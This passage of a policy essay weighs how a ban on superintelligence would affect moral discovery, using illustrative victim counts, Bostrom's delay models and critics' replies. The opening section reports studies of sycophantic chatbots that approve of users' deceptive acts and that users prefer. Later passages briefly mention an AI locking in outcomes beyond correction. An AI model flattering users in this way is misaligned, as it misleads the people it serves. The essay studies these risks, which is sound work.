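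A chatbot that flatters its users is bad at helping them find their moral errors. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering model more highly and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers who compete for users a reason to keep the flattery. A cricket farmer who asks such a model whether his business is ethical may get the answer he hopes for. He would learn more by asking for the strongest case against it, or by describing the farm as if it belonged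 to someone else.

Relying on AI can also weaken people's own skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics solved 48% more problems correctly, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Nobody has shown the same effect for moral reasoning, but if it exists, it would support the Socratic design over the adviser.

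Widespread use of the same few tools could make people's views more alike. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models, each from a different company, influenced opinion. Advice from several models may therefore be less independent than it seems. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that a society needs people who see things differently because each notices errors that others miss. This fits the history of moral discovery, in which Quakers and other outsiders often saw a wrong before the majority did. But the evidence that AI narrows moral views is weak so far, and in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations.

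Developers also build their own values into the tools, sometimes without intending to. The designers of the Habermas Machine had to choose a rule for combining preferences, and that choice affects how much influence minorities have. Hackenburg and colleagues think companies that supply persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. If every major developer trained its models to avoid a subject that offended its customers, people who depended on those models might take much longer to recognise a wrong. The best protection is probably to have many developers, including some that publish their models so that others can modify them.

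### Which tools would remain under a restriction

How much of this help would survive a restriction on AI depends on what the law covers. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave nearly all of it, because most of the systems in this section do only one job, such as tracking crabs or classifying calls. The crab researchers ran theirs on a single consumer graphics card.

The temporary pause in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reach further, because it would cover general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. DeepMind based the Habermas Machine on a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens:

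6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²³

This is about one seventeenth of the threshold. The Socratic chatbot in Li and colleagues' study used Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. A model of that size would reach the threshold only after training on about 54 trillion tokens. Google reported 14 trillion for the largest model of the previous generation, so Gemma 4 is probably below the threshold too.

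The models that proved so persuasive, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, are probably above the threshold. Their developers do not publish how much computing they used, but outside estimates put even GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice the threshold. During the pause, people might still be able to use the existing versions to look for inconsistencies or suggest overlooked victims, but developers could not modify them to flatter users less.

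The permanent ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, which makes it harder to apply to general-purpose models. AI already persuades people better than experts do in text conversations, and the strongest models outperform most people at many other intellectual tasks. A regulator would have to decide which fields to count and whether to compare AI with ordinary people or experts. A strict reading could prohibit the models most useful for moral inquiry, while a lenient one could allow models much more capable than today's.

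Whether a system counts as a tool here also depends on how people use it. Claude Opus 4.6 is a tool when a biologist asks it to summarise studies of cricket pain and checks the summary. The same model would not be a tool if it ran an animal welfare agency and set the rules for cricket farms itself. Habermolt's representatives are a borderline case, because people state their opinions but leave the deliberation to AI. A persuasive chatbot that holds thousands of conversations is also borderline, because the campaigners who deploy it choose the message but cannot read every reply before it is sent.

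## How much forgoing superintelligence adds to the cost

A society that forgoes superintelligence will still have philosophers, scientists, campaigners and AI tools, and they will discover some of the same wrongs. The added harm is therefore limited to the people who would have been spared because a wrong would have ended sooner with superintelligence.

### Known, findable and unreachable errors

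Some moral errors are already known, meaning that somebody has made a sound case against the practice but society has not acted on it. If farming chickens is a moral catastrophe, it is a known error, because critics have condemned it for decades. Other errors are findable, meaning that people using AI tools would discover them, but later than a superintelligence would. If cricket farming is wrong and showing this takes another 30 years of experiments, it is a findable error. The remaining errors are unreachable, because people would never discover them with AI tools alone.

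A superintelligence that only gave advice would help least with known moral errors, because people already have the arguments against them. It would help people discover sooner the errors they would eventually have found on their own, and it would be the only way to discover the errors they could never find unaided. Some errors may be beyond even a superintelligence. These would continue with or without one, so they do not affect the comparison.

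Better tools would help people find moral errors sooner and might help them find some they otherwise could not. A ban on superintelligence that still allowed strong tools would therefore hinder moral discovery less than one that restricted them too.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative inputs that nobody has measured. We start with the 750,000 expected victims a year from Williams's fifteen practices, and assume that half are victims of known errors, 40% of findable errors and 10% of unreachable errors. We also assume that people with tools discover the findable errors 30 years later than a superintelligence would, and that pass-through is 0.2. We count victims over the next 100 years.

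| Kind of error | Expected victims per year | Delay in discovery | Pass-through | Expected victims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 375,000 | None | 0.2 | 0 |
| Findable | 300,000 | 30 years | 0.2 | 1.8 million |
| Unreachable | 75,000 | 100 years | 0.2 | 1.5 million |
| Total | 750,000 | | | 3.3 million |

If nothing changed, the fifteen practices would have 75 million expected victims over the century. Advice from a superintelligence would spare about 4% of them.

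Unreachable errors account for a tenth of the victims each year but nearly half of the added total, because people never discover them without superintelligence. A pass-through of 0.2 means that discovering one of these errors today would end it 20 years before the end of the century. Counting over 200 years instead would add 1.5 million more victims of unreachable errors but none of findable ones.

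The example favors superintelligence by assuming that the system exists today, discovers every error at once and is always right. If developers needed 20 years to build it, people with tools would be only ten years behind on the findable errors, and the total would drop from 3.3 million to 1.8 million. But the example also assumes that practices don't grow, and a new industry could have far more victims in 50 years than it has now.

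### Who acts on the findings

Suppose a handoff to the superintelligence raises pass-through to 1 and ends the known errors 30 years sooner than people would.

| Kind of error | Victims added if people would only have taken advice | Victims added if AI would have made the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 11.25 million |
| Findable | 1.8 million | 9 million |
| Unreachable | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
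| Total | 3.3 million | 27.75 million |

The superintelligence discovers the same errors at the same time in both columns. The second total is more than eight times the first only because the AI in that column acts on what it finds. Two people could therefore agree about everything a superintelligence would discover and still disagree greatly about the cost of forgoing it, if one would let it make the decisions and the other would not.

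The largest entry, 11.25 million, involves no moral discovery, because people could spare those victims by acting on arguments they already have. In the example, a society without superintelligence would make up for all 3.3 million victims of slower discovery if it ended its known errors about nine years sooner (3.3 million ÷ 375,000 a year). If it did nothing about those errors, better tools and advice would not help the largest group of victims.

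The figure for handoff also depends on the AI being right. If 20% of its verdicts were mistaken, and acting on a mistaken verdict did as much harm as acting on a correct one prevented, the figure would fall from 27.75 million to 16.65 million.

A count of victims also leaves out what people lose when they no longer govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this loss is probably small compared with the stakes. He points out that voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and that few people object to excluding children from voting. He finds it plausible that democracy matters only because it leads to good decisions. However, voters can remove a representative who decides badly. An irreversible handoff to an AI would take that power away, and people would need it most if the AI turned out to be wrong.

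### Are any errors unreachable?

The 10% share for unreachable errors is the hardest input to support. Williams thinks there is a real possibility that we are catastrophically wrong about something nobody has raised, but somebody may still be able to raise it. His own example is the possibility that a second consciousness is trapped in every human brain. Few people had considered this as a moral problem, yet he described it in a footnote and cited evidence for it.

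One reason to expect that humans could never discover some of their moral errors is that it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were just high enough to discover every moral truth. A chimpanzee could not learn what is wrong with slavery, however much time or equipment it had. But people, unlike chimpanzees, can write an argument down, divide it into small steps and get others to check each one. Human understanding may therefore be limited more by time and effort than by the kind of mind humans have.

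Long deadlocks in philosophy provide weaker evidence. Philosophers still disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes and about which beings are conscious. A superintelligence would help only if these questions are too hard for people, but they may instead have no answer or depend on evidence that nobody can obtain.

Experiments with AI could provide evidence by analogy. Researchers could ask a weaker and a stronger model to criticise the same practices, giving the weaker one more time and better tools. If the weaker model eventually raised every sound objection that the stronger one did, this would suggest that lower ability delays moral discovery but doesn't prevent it. If it kept missing some objections, and could not follow them even after the stronger model explained them, it would seem more likely that less able minds can never discover some moral errors. People would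 have to judge which objections were sound, so the experiment could not directly reveal an error beyond human understanding.

People might be unable to discover a moral error themselves but able to check a superintelligence's argument against it, as they can check a proof they could not have found. They would then have reason to act on the discovery. They would have less reason to act if they couldn't follow the argument even after an explanation, because they would have to take it on trust. If they ignored the discovery, its pass-through would be zero, and forgoing the advice would add no victims. Unreachable errors of this kind therefore matter mainly to someone who favours handoff.

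If no errors are unreachable, and the 10% of victims attributed to them suffer from findable errors instead, the total for advice falls from 3.3 million to 2.25 million. If 30% of victims suffer from unreachable errors and only 20% from findable ones, the total rises to 5.4 million.

### Comparison with the risk of extinction

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% risk of human extinction means about 82 million expected deaths. That is about 25 times the total for advice and three times the total for handoff. In the example, forgoing superintelligence would be worth it if it avoided an extinction risk of more than 0.04% for advice, or 0.34% for handoff. These thresholds apply to the net risk that superintelligence adds, because it might also prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic.

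This comparison treats each victim of a moral catastrophe as equivalent to a person who dies. It also counts only humans alive today on one side and only the victims in Williams's example on the other.

Counting animals can reverse the result. If land animals count 1/100 as much as humans, each year of farming them adds 44 million expected victims. If farming them is an error, it is mostly a known one, so advice would change little. But a handoff that ended it 30 years sooner would spare about 1.3 billion expected victims, equal to the expected deaths from a 16% risk of extinction. At a weight of 1/10,000, it would spare only 13 million. Insect farming is more likely to be a findable error, because scientists still know little about what insects feel. At a weight of 1/10,000 and a pass-through of 0.2, discovering 30 years later that it was wrong would add about 14 million expected victims,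 even if the superintelligence would only have given advice.

Human extinction would end farming too. If each animal counts 1/100 as much as a human, a century without farms would spare 4.4 billion expected victims, and a 1% chance of this would offset more than half of the 82 million human deaths. Few people would accept this as a point in favour of extinction. A count of victims includes only harms, so an empty world always scores best. A fuller comparison would also include the good in the lives that extinction would end or prevent.

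Future generations add most to the extinction side. About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, extinction would prevent 13 billion lives over the next century, and a 1% risk of extinction would prevent an expected 130 million, in addition to the 82 million deaths. The numbers become enormous over longer periods. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls a 2013 claim by Nick Bostrom that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, even the total for handoff is negligible by comparison. Haggstrom, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, nevertheless said he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took the claim literally.

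Considering the distant future can also make forgoing superintelligence look worse. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future under human control would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible future. If he is right and AI could achieve the best one, a permanent ban would lose more than 99% of that value, while a 1% risk of extinction would lose 1% of it in expectation. A ten-year delay would lose very little, since it is 0.001% of a million years. Someone who accepts his view should strongly oppose a permanent ban but be willing to wait a long time for a small improvement in safety.

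### Wrongs that superintelligence could make possible

The comparison should also include moral catastrophes that would not happen without superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital. He cites an estimate from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. If the owners of digital minds ignored the minds' interests, the suffering could far exceed that of any earlier catastrophe.

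A small chance of this would be enough to change the result. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that building superintelligence creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a society that wrongs a billion digital minds every year for a century. That would add 100 million expected victims (0.001 × 1 billion × 100), more than three times as many as handoff would spare in the example.

Superintelligence could also let people settle space before they have worked out how to divide its resources or what to use them for. Bentham's Bulldog worries that rival groups would use most of these resources to compete, or that people would spread factory farming across the galaxy. Even if nobody locked in present values, he expects values to drift towards those that spread most easily, which may not be good.

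The people who control a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for reaching superintelligence fairly soon. A commenter on the forum version thinks that AI which obeyed only the powerful could leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Another replies that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people. The first answers that powerful people also enjoy feeling superior, a motive machines can't remove. People whose labour nobody needed, and whose rulers had a superintelligence to watch them, would be much less able than earlier slaves to resist by running away, revolting or refusing to work.

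Bentham's Bulldog cites the dangers to digital minds and the misuse of space as reasons for handoff, because he expects wise AIs to handle them better than people would. But his argument compares handoff with human control in a world that already has superintelligence. Not building superintelligence would avoid many of the same dangers, or at least postpone them until people had thought about them more. Still, a society that banned it could fill data centres with simpler digital minds and mistreat them, because a system need not be superintelligent to suffer.

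### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of building superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

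His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

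which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

In practice, developers could wait while research made the launch safer. Bostrom's next model gives the delay that maximises life expectancy as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. A full year of waiting would lower the risk by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in that year. A fifth of those deaths don't count against waiting, because an immediate launch would have had a 20% chance of killing the same people, so the gain and the loss are nearly equal.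 If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

Bostrom also finds that the best delay is usually longer if we care less about the distant future, because the centuries of extra life count for less. It is shorter if we give more weight to the worst-off, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. In his later models, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest during this pause, when researchers can test the actual system.

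In these models, the costs of delay are deaths and years of lower-quality life, and moral discovery plays no part. Bostrom also mentions the risk of other disasters in the meantime. He notes that without superintelligence, humans and animals suffer widely, and that a superintelligence could advise on major decisions, but he includes neither point in his calculations. He leaves digital minds with moral status for later work, among several "arcane" considerations he regards as important but hard to handle.

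If superintelligence would do what Bostrom hopes, moral discovery would add little to his total. In the worked example, slower discovery adds 3.3 million victims over a century, which is as many people as die in 19 days at 170,000 deaths a day. Even the total for handoff equals less than six months of deaths. Medicine is therefore a stronger argument against a ban than moral discovery, unless one gives considerable weight to animals or the distant future.

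Adding moral discovery to Bostrom's model would also require changing whom it counts, because he considers only people alive today and most victims of the next century's moral errors have not been born. Counting them may require counting everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born, which would strengthen the case for caution. Some philosophers, however, would count only the victims, because they hold that it is bad for a future person to suffer but that nobody loses anything if a happy person never exists. This view gives more weight to moral discovery without giving more weight to extinction, but its defenders have to explain why a world with no future people would not be better than one in which some future people suffer.

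### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom objects most strongly to the limit on who counts in Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter, and Haggstrom cares about them too, but the calculation leaves out preferences like his. Bostrom says that he is setting the long-term future aside and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a paper that politicians and AI companies will read as a case for developing superintelligence quickly.

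Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in the forum discussion that years of healthy life leave out much of what people alive today want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom replies that the paper does discuss children, and that concern for them favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world. He agrees that the wish for humanity to survive needs an analysis he has not done. He describes the paper's viewpoint as one voice in a "moral parliament" and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth.

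Commenters disagree about how much people care about humanity's survival. One thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Another replies that birth rates are falling across the world and that governments spend little on the distant future. He cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Even so, people can reject a 20% chance of extinction without thinking it uniquely bad.

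Haggstrom also raises an objection about consent. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks goes too far, but he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The same objection applies to the worked example. Even if a superintelligence spared more victims than it was expected to kill, most of the people bearing the risk would not be the people it spared, and nobody would have asked them.

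Other commenters say that Bostrom gives too little attention to alternatives, such as freezing people who die in the hope of reviving them later. He agrees that progress in this or in anti-ageing medicine would make it worth waiting longer. Tools that speed up moral discovery would likewise reduce the cost of waiting. If they helped people discover the findable errors in 15 years instead of 30, slower discovery of those errors would add half as many victims.

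### Temporary and permanent restrictions

The table compares temporary restrictions with a permanent one, using the same illustrative inputs. It assumes that a superintelligence is available as soon as a restriction ends.

| Restriction | Victims added if people would only take advice | Victims added if AI would make the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 750,000 | 7.5 million |
| 30 years | 2.25 million | 22.5 million |
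| Permanent, counted over 100 years | 3.3 million | 27.75 million |

A ten-year restriction would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points for advice, or 0.1 for handoff. After 30 years, people with tools have discovered all the findable errors, and people have ended the known errors that AI would have ended sooner. A permanent ban therefore leads to more victims than a 30-year ban only if some errors are unreachable, in which case it keeps adding victims for as long as those practices last.

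A temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone intending it. For example, the conditions that the Statement on Superintelligence sets for lifting its prohibition might never be met. Bostrom describes how even a ban with a fixed end date could last, if each new group of leaders is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades and postpones the launch again. He thinks the danger is greatest under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, because no country could continue the work and show that it was safe. He adds that the system needed to enforce such a ban might push the world towards totalitarianism, which could lock in moral errors of its own.

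A ban in only one country might not prevent superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game theory paper on whether countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest, cites the objection that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. If China then built a superintelligence, the ban would change who controlled it and whose moral questions it answered, and people everywhere might still face the risk of extinction. The paper treats how bad losing control of the system would be as the key variable in whether countries would stop. It notes that an agreement could fail because countries have no good way to check each other's compliance.

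Williams's discussion of the Corwin Amendment is relevant to permanent bans, although he does not discuss AI. The amendment would have protected slavery from federal abolition and prevented any later amendment on the subject. Congress's motive was understandable, since Southern states were seceding because they feared abolition, and the promise might have prevented the Civil War. But Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong, and should have preferred a disastrous war to making the policy irrevocable.

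This reasoning counts against a ban on superintelligence that later generations could not lift. The ban's supporters might be wrong about the danger, or researchers might one day eliminate the danger. The ban might also prolong a moral catastrophe that nobody in 2026 can see. However, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be an ordinary law. Its prohibition would be permanent only in that it had no end date, and a later Congress could repeal it by majority vote. A constitutional amendment or a worldwide treaty with its own enforcement agency would be much closer to the Corwin Amendment.

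The same reasoning also counts against building superintelligence too soon. Human extinction would be permanent, and no legislature could undo a lock-in that an AI was powerful enough to defend. People can still build superintelligence after a ten-year ban, but they may not be able to go back once they have built it. A reversible ban therefore fits Williams's advice to stay flexible better than either an irrevocable ban or an early launch.

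The ban could include one of the sunset clauses that Williams recommends for other laws, so that it would expire after, say, ten years unless a legislature renewed it. This would force each generation to re-examine the evidence on safety, what tools had discovered and how much they still seemed unable to discover. But Williams proposed sunset clauses for policies that people can restore if they regret losing them. If a deadlocked Congress let this ban lapse by accident, a company might build a superintelligence before anyone could reinstate it. A safer version would require a vote every ten years but keep the ban in force unless a majority voted to lift it.
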